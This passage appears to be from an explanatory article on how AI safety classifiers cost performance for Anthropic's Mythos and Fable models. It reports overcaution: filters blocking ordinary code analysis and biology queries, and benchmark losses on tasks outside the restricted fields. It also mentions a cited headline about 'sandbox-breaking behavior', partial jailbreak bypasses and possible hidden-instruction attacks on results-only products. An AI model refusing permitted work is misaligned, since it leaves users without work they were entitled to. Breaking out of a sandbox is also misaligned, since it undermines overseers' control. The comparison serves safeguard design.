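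Other security researchers had similar complaints. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, describes experts who found that simple tasks such as analysing code kept triggering the filters. Some considered this reason enough not to use the model. Biologists had even more reason to complain, because at first they got the fallback model for almost every query in their field. Anthropic had expected their frustration.

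The safeguards also affect work outside these fields. The best published measurement of this effect comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult tasks in subjects such as physics simulation, engineering design and formal proofs. Anthropic ran each task 10 times with Mythos 5.1 and 15 times with the other models.

| Model | Score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
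| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |

Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points, or about 8%, lower than Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 8.6 points and Fable 5.1 beat it by 3.5, so the safeguards removed more than half of the improvement over Opus 5 on this test.

These figures are approximate. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the gap is about two standard errors. Chance could produce a gap that large in roughly one comparison in 20. But in a footnote on its launch page, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened", so newer classifiers might narrow it. The blogger paddo, who quotes the footnote in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), points out that cybersecurity is not among the test's listed subjects, so users lost performance on work that the safeguards were never meant to restrict.

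On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task that its safeguards interrupted. On most other tests, a fallback model completed the task and could still earn marks. A developer whose software has no fallback model faces something closer to the OSWorld case.

Safeguards have interrupted users less often since June. By September, Anthropic's updates had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% and, by its own estimate, cyber interventions in Claude Code by about 60%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests of Fable 5.2 showed a 55% drop in blocked requests, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards no weaker than the old ones. These percentages measure different things, so multiplying them would not give the total improvement. Part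 of the cyber reduction for Fable 5.1 came from looser rules on looking for software flaws. The rest came from more accurate classifiers, which help honest users without helping attackers.

### Choosing a design

A company can choose a different design for each subject. Removing knowledge from the model suits dangerous biology better than cybersecurity. For now, classifiers and products that return only results are more practical for cybersecurity, even though a user who jailbreaks the classifiers could get much more from the model than if the knowledge had been removed.

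| Design | What a breach yields | Access needed | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model trained on filtered data | Little, until someone supplies the missing knowledge | Chat access to supply documents; fine-tuning access or the weights to retrain | A training run for each version, and some lost knowledge in related subjects | Good for biology in models of up to 6.9 billion weights; weak for cybersecurity |
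| Older or weaker public model | Only what the weaker model can do | Chat access | The public loses improvements in every subject | Good, because companies can measure the weaker model's ability directly |
| Removable parts of one network | Little, as long as the server keeps the parts switched off | As for a separate model, or a fault in the server | More complicated training, with about 6% more computing in one experiment | Promising in models of up to 5 billion weights; untested after post-training |
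| Several layers around one complete network | Potentially everything the permissive version can do | Chat or API access | Mistaken blocks, weaker fallback answers, stored data and constant maintenance | Extensive tests on Fable 5 and 5.1, which found partial bypasses but no universal jailbreak |
| Results-only product | Findings about code that the customer may not own, and possibly more if hidden instructions work | An account with the product | Customers can do only the tasks that the company has built | Mostly reasoning, with no published attack tests |
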